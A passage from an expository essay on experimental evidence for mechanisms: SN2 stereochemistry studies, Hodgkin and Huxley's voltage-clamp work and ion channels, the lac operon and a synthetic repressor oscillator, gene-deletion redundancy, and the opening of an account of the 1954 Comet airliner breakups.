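The ratio compares two averages, so it cannot show that the molecules that exchanged were the ones that inverted. *Oxygen exchange as a function of racemization in 1-phenyl-1-ethanol* (1990) reports separate measurements of these processes for an alcohol in acid. The rate constants, in units of 10⁻⁴, were 5.9 for exchange without inversion, 4.1 for inversion without exchange, and 7.6 for both together. In inversion without exchange, the departing water molecule apparently rejoins on the other side. On these figures, optical rotation would disappear 1.7 times as fast as oxygen exchanged, since 2 × (4.1 + 7.6) is 23.4 and 5.9 +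 7.6 is 13.5. From those two totals alone, a chemist would infer that 87 per cent of exchanges invert the molecule, but the true figure is 56 per cent. This problem is less serious for iodooctane, where racemisation depends on added iodide, because a molecule that lost and regained its own iodine would not need any.

The ratio also doesn't establish that the reaction happens in a single step. Scott and Summers (1998) showed in *On the relationship between the rate constants for racemization and isotopic exchange* that the ratio would still be exactly two if the arrangement halfway through the reaction were a short-lived intermediate instead of a transition state. They call the ratio a necessary but not sufficient condition for SN2.

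In *Nucleophilic Substitution at Heteroatoms*, Mikołajczyk, Cypryk and colleagues (2022) reconsidered three reactions at phosphorus and sulfur atoms for which chemists had used Hughes's method and found inversion each time. By calculating the energy of the atoms along each path, they found that one reaction, which exchanges chloride at phosphorus, goes in a single step. The other two pass through an intermediate in which the central atom holds both the incoming and the outgoing group. The same evidence therefore fits both mechanisms. They keep the one-step route for carbon, but point out that phosphorus and sulfur can form the extra bond more readily.

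Hodgson noticed that the 1935 experiment had not ruled out another explanation, in which the attacker is a whole molecule of sodium iodide instead of a free iodide ion. Either attacker would exchange iodine and invert the carbon. Hodgson set out to distinguish them by comparing salts that split into ions to different degrees. An experiment can eliminate only explanations that predict different results, and chemists design experiments around the explanations they have thought of. According to Bunton, Ingold believed that he could write "Finis" to a problem, whereas Bunton thought that new methods would always require new interpretations.

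### An additional route

By 2008 the reaction of chloride with methyl iodide was a textbook example of SN2. Mikosch and colleagues (2008), in *Imaging nucleophilic substitution dynamics*, fired a beam of chloride ions and a beam of methyl iodide molecules at each other in a vacuum and recorded the speed and direction of the iodide ions that came out. In slow collisions the iodide flew off in all directions, because the chloride and methyl iodide stuck together and tumbled before separating. In faster collisions most of the iodide left in the direction the chloride had been travelling, as expected if the chloride struck the carbon on the side opposite the iodine and knocked the iodine off.

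But some of the fast collisions produced slow iodide ions, which meant that much of the energy had gone into the other product. Computer simulations suggested that in these collisions the chloride hits the methyl group and sets it spinning around the heavy iodine atom before substitution takes place. The team called this the *roundabout* mechanism, and Wu, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Roundabout Mechanism of Ion−Molecule Nucleophilic Substitution Reactions*, specify that the methyl group makes half a turn or several turns first. The older methods could hardly have found this route, because it gives the same products and methyl iodide has no mirror-image form for a polarimeter to detect.

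The relevance of this to ordinary chemistry is debatable. In Chemistry World's *Pioneering experiments show SN2 is more complex than previously thought*, the chemist Arieh Warshel objected that reactions in solution are quite different because the solvent molecules drive them. Another reason for doubt is that the roundabout appeared at a collision energy of 1.9 electronvolts, roughly fifty times the average energy of a molecule's motion at room temperature.

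Researchers have since found routes that break the rule of inversion. Lu, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling a flip-over retention mechanism*, studied the reaction of chloride with tert-butyl iodide, in which three carbon groups crowd the reacting carbon. In their simulations, which agree well with the measured directions and speeds of the iodide, the bulky group sometimes turns over before the chloride attaches, and the molecule keeps its form. This happened in 1.1 per cent of substitutions at 1.1 electronvolts and 7.4 per cent at 2.2. When the researchers blocked elimination in the simulations, substitution roughly doubled. This suggests that in the gas phase, such molecules rarely undergo SN2 in large part because of competition from elimination, and not because of crowding, the usual explanation. The flip-over route has a much higher energy barrier than attack from behind, so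 it should be extremely rare at room temperature, and a chemist who wants to invert a molecule in a flask can ignore it.

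## Biology: the nerve impulse

Much like chemists studying substitution, physiologists studying nerves in the 1940s could measure a process but could not see the molecules that carried it out. A nerve cell signals by sending brief electrical pulses, called *action potentials*, along a thin fibre, the *axon*. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations that predict the shape and speed of these pulses, though nobody yet knew which parts of the cell's membrane produced them.

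### Why the voltage reverses

The inside of a resting axon is electrically negative. Huxley (2002) recalls pushing an electrode down squid axons with Hodgkin and finding about −45 millivolts at rest and about +40 at the peak of an impulse. They published these measurements without explaining why the voltage went past zero. If an impulse merely made the membrane leaky to all ions, the voltage should have risen to zero and stopped.

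Sodium could account for it. Sea water contains five to ten times as much sodium as the inside of an axon, and sodium ions carry a positive charge. If the membrane suddenly let sodium through and little else, sodium would flow in until the inside became positive enough to hold back any more. The Nernst equation gives the voltage at which that happens:

E = (RT/F) ln([Na] outside / [Na] inside)

Here R is the gas constant, T is the absolute temperature and F is the charge on one mole of singly charged ions. At 8 °C, RT/F is about 24 mV, so a sevenfold difference in concentration gives roughly +47 mV, a little above the peak of the impulse.

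This idea was hard to test on a normal impulse because the voltage affects how easily ions cross the membrane, while the current those ions carry changes the voltage. The whole cycle takes a few thousandths of a second.

### The voltage clamp

The voltage clamp breaks this loop by holding the voltage constant. Hodgkin, Huxley and Katz based their version on the work of Kenneth Cole and George Marmont, and described it in *Measurement of Current-Voltage Relations in the Membrane of the Giant Axon* (1952). They used squid because its giant axon is about half a millimetre thick, wide enough to take a glass rod wound with two fine silver wires. One wire measured the voltage across the membrane. An amplifier compared this with the voltage they had chosen, and sent current through the other wire to cancel any difference. The current the amplifier supplied was the current crossing the membrane,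 so they could record it.

Holding the voltage constant also simplifies the recorded current. Some of the current across a membrane only changes the charge stored on its two surfaces, and this part is proportional to how fast the voltage is changing. It therefore disappears after a brief surge at the start, leaving the current that ions carry through the membrane.

When the experimenters made the inside 65 mV more positive and held it there, current flowed first inward, reaching 0.6 mA/cm², and then outward, reaching 1.3 mA/cm². A 65 mV change in the other direction produced a steady current of only about 0.03 mA/cm². The inward current was strange because the same voltage change would drive current outward through an ordinary resistor. But it was about the right size to explain the impulse, since without the clamp it would have raised the voltage at 750 volts per second, about as fast as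 a real impulse rises.

The voltage clamp is an intervention in Woodward's sense, because its amplifier sets the voltage regardless of how the ions move. This let Hodgkin and Huxley show that the membrane's permeability depends on the voltage, not the current. At a fixed voltage, the sodium current rose and fell on the same schedule even when they had removed enough sodium from the bath to reverse the current's direction.

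### Separating the two currents

*Currents Carried by Sodium and Potassium Ions Through the Membrane* (Hodgkin and Huxley, 1952) describes an experiment to find out which ions carried the inward current. Hodgkin and Huxley replaced the sodium in the sea water with choline, a positive ion that they treated as inert. The inward current vanished and a small early outward current appeared instead, as one would expect if sodium could now only leave the axon. The late outward current fell by only 15 to 20 per cent. The inward current returned when they restored the sodium.

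They also made a quantitative test. At one particular voltage, no net sodium current should flow, and the Nernst equation predicts how far that voltage shifts when the bath contains less sodium. With a tenth of the normal sodium, the predicted shift was about 55 mV, and three measurements gave 54, 55 and 56 mV. With three tenths, the predicted shift was 28.9 mV and the measured shift was 30 mV. These results are hard to explain unless sodium carries the current.

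The clamp still recorded only the sum of the currents, so Hodgkin and Huxley separated them by calculation. They assumed that changing the bath left the potassium current alone and multiplied the sodium current by the same factor, k, at every moment. If A is the total ionic current in sea water and B the total in the low-sodium bath, both at the same voltage, then

A = sodium + potassium

B = k × sodium + potassium

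Subtracting B from A shows that the sodium current is (A − B)/(1 − k), and the potassium current is the rest. To find k, they compared the two records at the very start, assuming that the potassium current had not yet changed.

The calculated potassium curves had the same general shape at every voltage, including the voltage with no sodium current to subtract. This supports the assumptions, though the method was less reliable at later times, when some of the calculated sodium currents changed direction for no physical reason. The experiment did not show that potassium carried the late current. Potassium was leaving the axon, so changing the potassium concentration outside would hardly have affected the current. Hodgkin and Huxley instead identified the current from earlier evidence about the falling phase of the impulse and from unpublished experiments with radioactive tracers in cuttlefish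 axons.

### The equations

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A Quantitative Description of Membrane Current and Its Application to Conduction*, put these results together in one equation:

I = C dV/dt + g_K n⁴(V − V_K) + g_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + g_L(V − V_L)

I is the total current through a square centimetre of membrane, and V is how far the voltage has moved from its resting value. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, and C is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The next two terms are the potassium and sodium currents, and the last is a small leak of other ions. V_K, V_Na and V_L are the voltages at which the potassium, sodium and leak currents stop. The g's are *conductances*, which measure how easily ions get through. The potassium and sodium conductances are maximum values, and n⁴ and m³h are the fractions of those maximums available at a given moment.

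The variables n, m and h each lie between 0 and 1 and follow the same kind of rule. For n it is

dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn

where α and β depend only on the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley chose formulas for them that fitted the clamp records. At any fixed voltage, n therefore moves towards a final value, quickly at first and then more slowly.

The equations use powers such as n⁴ because the conductances rise with a delay but fall without one. When n rises from 0 towards 1, n⁴ reaches only 2 per cent of its final value after half a time constant, but when n falls from 1 towards 0, n⁴ loses 86 per cent of its initial value in the same time. One can picture four particles that must all be in place before potassium can pass. *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* explains that a single particle moving away is therefore enough to stop the flow.

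The formulas in the 1952 paper give the following values for an axon at 6.3 °C when an experimenter makes the inside 50 mV more positive and holds it there. In one time constant, a variable covers about 63 per cent of the distance to its final value.

| Variable | Effect | Value at rest | Final value | Time constant (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | Turns the sodium current on as it rises | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.3 |
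| h | Turns the sodium current off as it falls | 0.60 | 0.01 | 1.1 |
| n | Turns the potassium current on as it rises | 0.32 | 0.86 | 2.1 |

An impulse depends on these differences in speed. A large enough stimulus raises m, sodium flows in, and the inside becomes more positive, which raises m further. This feedback drives the voltage up towards the point where sodium would stop flowing. Meanwhile, h falls, which shuts off the sodium current, and n rises, which lets potassium out and makes the inside negative again. Since n is slow to fall back, the voltage dips below its resting value for a while. The axon cannot fire again for a short time after each impulse because h must first recover and n must fall.

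### Predicting the speed

The formulas came entirely from experiments on clamped axons, in which no impulse can occur. A fairer test was to use them to predict how an axon behaves when its voltage is free to change.

In a travelling impulse, current that enters at one place flows along the inside of the axon and raises the voltage further on. Hodgkin and Huxley added this current to their equation, but the new equation included the impulse's speed, which they didn't know. They guessed a speed and worked through the equation in small steps. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage went towards plus or minus infinity, so they tried other speeds until the voltage returned to its resting level after the impulse.

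The calculation gave a constant, K, of 10.47 per millisecond, which depends only on the membrane. The speed is then

speed = √(Ka/2RC)

where a is the radius of the axon, R the electrical resistance of its contents and C again the membrane's capacity. They had measured these on one particular axon: 0.238 millimetres, 35.4 ohm-centimetres and 1 microfarad per square centimetre. The predicted speed was 18.8 metres per second, and the impulse in that axon actually travelled at 21.2.

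The prediction was 11 per cent too low, which is impressive for equations that nobody had adjusted to fit the speed of an impulse. The test is somewhat less strict than that figure suggests, because speed varies with the square root of K, and K would have to be about 27 per cent larger to give the measured speed. But the same equations predicted the size and shape of the impulse, the recovery period and the smallest stimulus that would set off an impulse (about 6 mV, against a measured 8). They even reproduced an odd effect in which an axon fires at the end of a current that has been making its inside more negative. That current raises h and lowers n, so when it stops, the sodium current is unusually strong and the potassium current unusually weak.

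Some predictions were less accurate. The calculated impulse had too sharp a peak, mainly because the potassium current started too early. The calculated amount of potassium crossing the membrane with each impulse was also too large, and Hodgkin and Huxley had no satisfactory explanation for this error.

### What the fit did not show

Hodgkin and Huxley suggested a physical meaning for their variables. Potassium might cross where four charged particles had moved into position, and sodium where three had moved and a fourth was not blocking the way. But they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind. They thought equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the impulse equally well.

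The sodium current rises and then falls even when the voltage stays the same. A separate blocking particle could cause the fall, which would suggest two variables with simple equations. Alternatively, the particles that let sodium through could change chemically after they move, which would suggest one variable with a more complicated equation. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the two variables because they were easier to work with. They could also have fitted the potassium data better with a fifth or sixth power, but decided that it was not worth the extra trouble. Because they chose the exponent partly for convenience, it is not a reliable count of the particles.

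A good fit had also misled them before. In 1949 they had proposed that negatively charged carrier molecules moved sodium across the membrane one ion at a time. This proposal gave roughly the right relation between voltage and sodium current shortly after a voltage change. However, carriers moving inward would first have produced a large outward current, and the clamp records showed none.

The data supported some conclusions about the parts. The sodium conductance grew by a factor of e (about 2.7) for each 4 mV. If it depended on a single charge moving across the membrane, that growth would take 25 mV, so something in the membrane behaved as if it carried about six charges. Hodgkin and Huxley could not detect any current from its movement, so such components had to be fairly rare, with many sodium ions crossing at each one. But they could not tell from the recordings what the component was.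 Hodgkin later wrote that electrical data alone would give "only very general information" about the system (quoted in Craver's *When mechanistic models explain*).

### Finding the parts

We now know that ions cross through *channels*, proteins with a pore that can open and close. Some later accounts credit Hodgkin and Huxley with this idea, but *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* points out that none of their papers mention ion channels. In the 1960s, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong began to argue for protein pores with gates. According to Hille, whom Craver quotes, prominent scientists at the annual biophysics meetings between 1965 and 1973 would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to declare that it implied nothing about mechanism.

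Narahashi, Moore and Scott (1964), in *Tetrodotoxin Blockage of Sodium Conductance Increase in Lobster Giant Axons*, found that very low concentrations of tetrodotoxin, a pufferfish poison, abolished the sodium current and left the potassium current intact. The poison separated, in the axon itself, two currents that Hodgkin and Huxley had separated by algebra. This confirmed, in another laboratory and another animal, that the currents take different routes, but it did not show whether those routes were pores.

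Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded from one channel at a time by pressing a fine glass pipette against a muscle cell, so that it picked up the current from only a tiny patch of membrane. In *Single-channel currents recorded from membrane of denervated frog muscle fibres* (1976), they reported that the current through each channel switched on and off in abrupt steps. Sakmann explained in his Nobel lecture that they used muscle that had lost its nerve supply because it grows receptors outside the usual junction with the nerve, and each opening lasts three to five times longer. Each open channel had a conductance of about 20 picosiemens (trillionths of a siemens). At 100 mV, roughly 12 million ions pass through each second, which is much easier to explain if they flow through a pore than if a carrier has to move each one across.

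But these channels open in response to a chemical, acetylcholine, not voltage, so the 1976 recordings did not directly confirm anything about the sodium or potassium currents in a nerve. In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Neher recorded single sodium channels in rat muscle cells. Levy's *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* describes how each channel opened and closed at random, while several hundred recordings added together gave a smooth curve like the current of a whole cell.

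*Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* recounts how Roderick MacKinnon and colleagues crystallised a potassium channel in 1998 and used X-rays to work out its atomic structure. This method does not rely on electrical recording, so it is unlikely to share the errors of the clamp or the pipette. The channel was a ring of four identical proteins around a pore. It came from a bacterium and did not open in response to voltage, so the structure could not show how a nerve's channels sense voltage.

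Some of the guesses from 1952 turned out well. Levy notes that a potassium channel in a nerve has four subunits that change shape when it opens, which matches the fourth power. Levy also notes that part of the protein can swing into the mouth of a channel and block it, much like the imagined blocking particle. But the channel opens by twisting, not by particles moving from one side of the membrane to the other. Craver calls the correspondence "merely fortuitous". That seems a little harsh, since the delay in the potassium current was evidence that several things had to happen before a channel opened, though not exactly four.

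### Did the model explain the impulse?

Craver argues that the equations by themselves do not explain the action potential. He compares them to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear using epicycles that nobody had to believe were real. The formulas for n, m and h reproduce the changes in conductance without identifying their causes, and a table of numbers could do the same. Craver adds that equations do not show which quantity causes which, as with the flagpole and its shadow. He grants that Hodgkin and Huxley's wider knowledge of ions and membranes gave them a partial explanation, or a *sketch*, but thinks that only the discovery of how channels work completed it.

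Levy replies that Craver conflates the question of what makes a channel open with the question of how the opening of many channels produces an impulse. The model does not explain the first, but Levy thinks it explains the second *because* it leaves out what the channels are made of. It needs only a large number of gates that open and close independently, with a probability that depends on the voltage. If each gate is open a quarter of the time, the number open at any moment typically varies by about 17 per cent among 100 gates, but by less than 0.2 per cent among a million. The total current is therefore smooth although every gate behaves at random. Researchers have since adapted the equations to other nerve cells by adding further currents, often without knowing the structure of the channels involved.

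Levy admits that Hodgkin and Huxley never set out this picture explicitly. They had some evidence for it, such as the failure of the carrier model, but their smooth curves could also have come from gates that open gradually. Only single-channel recordings showed that the gates switch fully on and off. These recordings partly support Levy's argument, because they settled the question without anyone needing to know the structure of a channel. But in 1952 the picture was still a reasonable guess, so Levy may be crediting the model with more than Hodgkin and Huxley had established.

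Quoting Hodgkin and Huxley has not settled the matter. Craver quotes their warning about the mechanism, while Levy quotes the next paragraph, where they call changes in permeability "a sufficient explanation" of the phenomena they had fitted. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, also argues that Craver misreads them and that the model is both causal and, in an important sense, explanatory. The two passages are compatible, because Hodgkin and Huxley thought they had shown that changes in permeability cause the impulse but had not shown what causes those changes.

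The comparison with Ptolemy therefore fits n, m and h much better than it fits the rest of the equation. An experimenter can remove the sodium current with choline or tetrodotoxin and observe the effect, which is impossible with Ptolemy's circles. Clamp experiments also showed the direction of causation, since changing the voltage from outside changed the conductances. Craver could correctly answer that this knowledge comes from the experiments and not from the equations, but then the disagreement is partly about how much to count as "the model".

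In practice, whether the 1952 equations are enough depends on what one wants to change. One can use them to calculate how the impulse will respond to less sodium in the bath or a thicker axon. But someone designing a drug to block the sodium channel, or working out why an inherited change in the protein causes disease, needs to know about the channel itself.

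## Biology: how a bacterium switches a gene on and off

Hodgkin and Huxley could change the amount of sodium around an axon, but they could not remove the part of the membrane that let sodium through. By contrast, geneticists studying bacteria in the 1950s could disable single parts of a cell, or move them into another cell, years before anyone had isolated those parts.

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can live on lactose, the sugar in milk, if it has the enzyme β-galactosidase. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and this one splits lactose in two. Without lactose, the cell makes hardly any of it. A suitable sugar-like compound raises production nearly a thousandfold, according to *Strains with the Promoter Deletion L1 Synthesize An Altered lac Repressor*. Biologists wanted to know how a sugar could make a cell produce the enzyme that digests it.

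The sugar sets off production of the enzyme by acting on something else in the cell, not on the enzyme itself. *From enzymatic adaptation to allosteric transitions* (Monod, 1965) recounts the evidence for this. Isotope experiments showed that the cell builds the enzyme from scratch rather than remodelling an existing protein. Some compounds that the enzyme could not digest were powerful *inducers*, meaning that they set off production, while others that it digested easily were not inducers at all. Inducers even worked in mutants whose faulty enzyme could not bind them.

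### The parts of the switch

Three neighbouring genes specify the proteins involved. Gene z specifies β-galactosidase, and gene y specifies a permease, which brings lactose into the cell. The third specifies an enzyme whose purpose Monod still did not know in 1965. The cell copies all three genes into one strand of *messenger RNA*, which lasts only minutes, and builds the proteins from it.

Another gene, i, specifies the *repressor*. This protein binds to the *operator*, a short stretch of DNA at one end of the group, and while it is bound the cell can hardly copy the three genes. When lactose arrives, the cell converts a little of it into a related sugar, which binds to the repressor and changes its shape so that the repressor comes off the operator. The cell can then make the enzyme. When the lactose runs out, the repressor binds to the operator again. Monod and his colleague François Jacob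 called a group of genes with a shared operator an *operon*.

### Breaking a gene and moving it

The first clue came from mutants that made the enzyme, the permease and the third protein without any inducer. Each protein has its own gene, so the mutation had to be in something that controlled all three, which turned out to be gene i. The mutant gene might produce an inducer inside the cell, or the normal gene might produce an inhibitor that the mutants had lost. Monod had long leaned towards internal inducers.

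Mating experiments could separate the two. A "male" bacterium can pass DNA to a "female" without passing on the rest of its contents. Jacob (1965), in *Genetics of the bacterial cell*, describes how Elie Wollman interrupted matings with a kitchen blender and found that the genes enter in a fixed order, each at a set time. Experimenters could therefore put a chosen gene into many cells at a known time.

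Arthur Pardee, Jacob and Monod used this method at the Pasteur Institute in Paris between 1957 and 1959, as Mishra recounts in *The Genetic Control and Cytoplasmic Expression of 'Inducibility'*. Here i⁺ and z⁺ stand for working genes, and i⁻ and z⁻ for broken ones. In one mating, i⁺z⁺ males passed their genes to i⁻z⁻ females, and in the reverse mating, i⁻z⁻ males passed theirs to i⁺z⁺ females. Both matings produced cells with the same combination of genes, so any difference had to come from what the female cell already contained.

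Without an inducer, the first mating produced enzyme within minutes, and production stopped after about two hours (time course from the University of Pittsburgh). The reverse mating produced none. Memorial University's *PAJAMO Experiment* explains why this counts against the internal inducer. If i⁻ made one, the reverse mating should have produced enzyme soon after i⁻ arrived. A repressor made by i⁺ explains both results. The i⁻ females contained no repressor, so the incoming z⁺ gene worked at once, until the incoming i⁺ gene had produced enough repressor to stop it. The i⁺ females in the reverse mating already had repressor, so they made no enzyme.

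Monod concluded that an inducer works by "inhibiting an inhibitor". He had discussed this possibility before without taking it very seriously, and credits the physicist Leo Szilard with removing his doubts.

Breaking a part, restoring it and moving it elsewhere provide different evidence about what it does. Breaking gene i shows that normal control depends on it in some way, but the procedure might also have damaged something else. If supplying a working copy restores normal control, other damage is unlikely to explain the loss. Moving z⁺ into a new cell shows which behaviour comes with the gene and which depends on its surroundings. Here the gene gave the cell the ability to make the enzyme, and the surroundings determined whether the cell used that ability.

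Jacob describes how Monica Riley, in Pardee's laboratory, transferred DNA loaded with radioactive phosphorus into cells and let the decaying phosphorus destroy the gene for the enzyme. The cells then lost the ability to make the enzyme. This was evidence against the view, held by many biologists, that a gene left a stable template in the cell, because such a template should have kept working after the gene was destroyed. The result helped lead Jacob and others to propose messenger RNA.

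### Cells with two copies

If the repressor is a signal, something has to receive it, and damage to either the sender or the receiver would leave the genes on. Jacob compares this to a house with two doors, each controlled by its own radio receiver, and two transmitters that both broadcast the signal to stay shut. If one transmitter breaks, the other still keeps both doors shut, but if one receiver breaks, only its door opens.

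Bacteria normally have only one copy of each gene, so Jacob's group added a second copy on a small separate piece of DNA. In *L'opéron*, Jacob, Perrin and colleagues (1960) started from cells with two working copies of i and looked for mutants that made the enzyme without an inducer. Losing one copy of i would not have this effect, so damaged operators were easier to find. They also used versions of z that produce an inactive protein, which they could measure separately with antibodies to tell which copy of z was switched on.

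The table gives the predictions, with a slash between the two copies. An operator marked oᶜ no longer binds the repressor, and a gene marked iˢ makes a repressor that no longer responds to inducers. "On" means the cell makes working β-galactosidase.

| Genes in the cell | Without inducer | With inducer | Hypothesis ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| i⁺o⁺z⁺ | Off | On | The cell always makes the enzyme |
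| i⁻o⁺z⁺ | On | On | The cell needs the product of i to make the enzyme |
| i⁻o⁺z⁺ / i⁺o⁺z⁻ | Off | On | i⁻ makes an internal inducer, or i⁺ acts only on its own DNA strand |
| i⁺oᶜz⁺ / i⁺o⁺z⁻ | On | On | A working operator makes an inhibitor that spreads through the cell |
| i⁺oᶜz⁻ / i⁺o⁺z⁺ | Off | On | A damaged operator makes an inducer that spreads through the cell |
| iˢo⁺z⁺ / i⁺o⁺z⁺ | Off | Off | Inducers turn the genes on without acting on the repressor |

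The two cells with a damaged operator contain exactly the same parts. They differ only in which operator sits next to the working z gene, and this determines whether they make the enzyme without an inducer. This is a clear example of a mechanism that depends on how its parts are arranged. However, Jacob and colleagues report that the damaged operators left the genes only partly on.

Monod predicted the iˢ mutants before anyone had found them in this system. A repressor that could still bind the operator but no longer responded to inducers should keep the genes off permanently, even in a cell that also has a normal repressor. Monod and three colleagues isolated two such mutants, and Suzanne Bourgeois later isolated about twenty more. Combining iˢ with a damaged operator gives a further test. Macmillan's *Solved Problems* explains that this repressor shuts off every normal operator, but a z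 gene next to a damaged operator stays on. The repressor therefore acts through the operator and not, for instance, by destroying the enzyme.

### Isolating the repressor

In 1965 nobody had isolated a repressor. Monod compared himself to a police inspector who finds a corpse with a dagger in its back and can deduce that there is an assassin, but not how tall he is. RNA could have recognised a stretch of DNA, but probably only a protein could also recognise a small sugar. Bourgeois and colleagues then found genetic evidence that the repressor was a protein. Some i mutations were of a kind that stops a cell from finishing a protein, and other mutations known to correct this fault restored the repressor.

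Walter Gilbert and Benno Müller-Hill isolated the repressor in 1966 and showed that it was a protein. They tracked it in cell extracts by its ability to bind a radioactive inducer. They knew what to look for from the genetics, but their measurements had different sources of error from those of the mating experiments. A mistake about which genes had entered a cell, for example, could not make a protein bind an inducer in a test tube. In Hacking's terms, biologists had been manipulating the repressor's gene for years before they could manipulate the repressor itself.

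Schwartz and Beckwith, in *Mutants Missing a Factor Necessary for the Expression of Catabolite-Sensitive Operons*, describe a second control on the same genes as the switch. This control, the "glucose effect", reduces production when the cell has glucose. Monod's work had begun with this effect. In 1940 he noticed that bacteria given certain pairs of sugars grew, stopped completely and then grew again. The experiments with i and o answered a narrower question than the one he started with.

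### Building a clock from repressors

Scientists can also test their understanding of parts by building something new with them. In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler, at Princeton University, took three repressor genes that are not part of any natural biological clock and put them into *E. coli*. They arranged the genes in a ring, so that the lac repressor, LacI, blocked the gene for TetR, TetR blocked the gene for CI, and CI blocked the gene for LacI.

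Such a ring cannot settle with each gene fully on or fully off. If LacI is high, TetR is low, so CI is high, so LacI should be low. The levels can either settle somewhere in between or chase each other indefinitely. To find out which would happen, Elowitz and Leibler used two equations for each gene:

dm/dt = α/(1 + rⁿ) + α₀ − m

dp/dt = β(m − p)

Here m is the amount of the gene's messenger RNA, p is the amount of its protein, and r is the amount of the repressor that blocks the gene, measured in units of the amount that halves production. Without repressor, the rate of production is α plus a small leak, α₀, which the repressor cannot stop. n describes how sharply production falls as r rises. If n is 2, raising r from 1 to 3 cuts production, apart from the leak, from α/2 to α/10. Time is in units of the messenger RNA's lifetime, and β is the protein's decay rate divided by the messenger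 RNA's.

According to the equations, oscillation is more likely when unblocked genes are very active, repression is sharp with little leakage, and proteins decay about as fast as messengers. Bacterial proteins often last much longer than messengers, so Elowitz and Leibler attached a tag to each repressor that makes the cell destroy it sooner. They also added a gene for a green fluorescent protein under TetR's control so they could watch the cells brighten and dim under a microscope.

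At least 40 per cent of the cells in each of three films oscillated. The peaks were 160 minutes apart on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes. The cells divided every 50 to 70 minutes, so the oscillation continued from one generation to the next. Adding an inducer that disables LacI disrupted the oscillation, and cells with only the fluorescent gene did not oscillate similarly. This is good evidence that the ring caused the oscillation.

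The equations predicted perfectly regular oscillations, but many cells did not meet the criterion for oscillating, and sister cells drifted out of step. When Elowitz and Leibler simulated individual molecules that bound and decayed at random, the simulated oscillations became irregular too. The random opening of channels in an axon averages out because there are many of them, but a cell may have too few copies of a messenger RNA for this to happen. Chance could therefore explain much of the irregularity, though Elowitz and Leibler could not exclude other causes. The oscillations also stopped when the colony stopped growing, so they depended on the rest of the cell in ways that the model left out.

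Knowing which repressor blocks which gene was enough to design an oscillator, but not to predict how reliably it would run. Other researchers later removed some of the circuit's features, and the oscillations then stayed highly regular for hundreds of cell generations, which suggests that some of the irregularity came from the original design. Building a clock also does not show how natural clocks work. The daily clocks of many organisms seem to use activators as well as repressors.

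### When removing a gene changes nothing

Unlike breaking a lac gene, deleting a gene often has no visible effect. *Genetic redundancy* (2013) reports that only a minority of genes appear necessary for a cell to function normally. Boone's *Robustness and Modularity* cites the philosopher Sandra Mitchell's estimate that up to 30 per cent of gene deletions in mice have little or no evident effect, along with other estimates of 10 to 15 per cent.

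One possible reason is *redundancy*, in which another gene already does the same job, often because it began as a duplicate. An analysis of nearly all single-gene deletions in yeast, described in *Generating robustness* (Weitzman, 2003), suggested that duplicates provide some protection. An experimenter can test for this by deleting both copies. Another is *compensation*, in which other parts change what they do after the deletion. Wolfe (2000), in *Robustness*, suggested that unrelated genes, rather than duplicates, may keep genetic networks stable. Each explanation could be right for different genes.

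Sometimes the cell's DNA changes as well. The Scientist's *One Gene Two Mutations* reports that deleting any single yeast gene can lead to further mutations elsewhere. The Saccharomyces Genome Database's *New & Noteworthy* adds that separately made strains lacking the same gene often adapted in similar ways. Repeating a deletion is therefore a less reliable check, because several strains may give the same result and all carry a second mutation. Restoring the gene is a better check, because if the strain does not return to normal, something else has probably changed.

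Mitchell concludes, more radically, that systems that compensate for a deleted gene are not *modular*. In a modular system, one can disrupt one causal relationship and leave the others as they were. Researchers normally assume this when they infer a part's role by removing it. But if the remaining genes reorganise after a deletion, researchers are studying a different network from the one that contained the deleted gene. Mitchell also concludes that biology needs new concepts of causation and that no single experimental method will suit every complex system.

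Boone thinks this goes too far, because some effects that seem to be missing just haven't been discovered yet. When the German Mouse Clinic examined more than 80 lines of altered mice, it found previously unknown effects in 95 per cent of them. Mice without a certain receptor seemed normal until researchers made them swim for an unrelated test and noticed that they stayed wet. Their coats held nearly twice as much water as usual, and they had trouble regulating their temperature.

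Boone also argues that compensation often works through feedback, which takes time. A spider that loses a leg walks badly at first and recovers as it adjusts the movements of its other legs. Watching the spider immediately after the loss can show what the leg did, but an observer who waits may conclude that it did nothing. The 1959 matings illustrate the same point, since an experimenter who measured production only after two hours would have missed the period when the cells had z⁺ but not yet enough repressor.

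This is a good reply to the claim that biology needs new concepts of causation, but it helps less with an ordinary gene deletion. A mouse that lacks a gene from conception has had its whole development to compensate, and it can't be observed before the deletion. Mitchell is therefore right that the absence of an effect in such a mouse is little evidence of what the gene normally does. The same caution applies to neural networks, because when one part is removed, the remaining parts can sometimes compensate within a single run.

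## Engineering: why the Comet airliners broke up

Engineers who investigate a failed machine usually start out knowing far more about it than Monod and Jacob knew about their bacteria. They have drawings of every part, measurements of how the materials behave, and often a second machine of the same design that they can destroy in tests. British investigators had all of these in 1954, when two Comets, the first model of jet airliner, broke up in the air. But the manufacturer, de Havilland, had them too, and it had been confident that the cabin was safe.

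The Comet flew above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. The air there is too thin to breathe, so the cabin held air at the pressure found at 8,000 feet. This air pushed outward on the skin with about 50 per cent more force than in other pressurised airliners. To save weight, de Havilland made most of the skin only 0.71 millimetres thick.

### Two accidents and a list of suspects

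On 10 January 1954, a Comet known as Yoke Peter, after the last letters of its registration, left Rome for London. About twenty minutes later, a radio message from its captain broke off mid-sentence, and the aircraft fell into the sea near Elba. All 35 people on board died.

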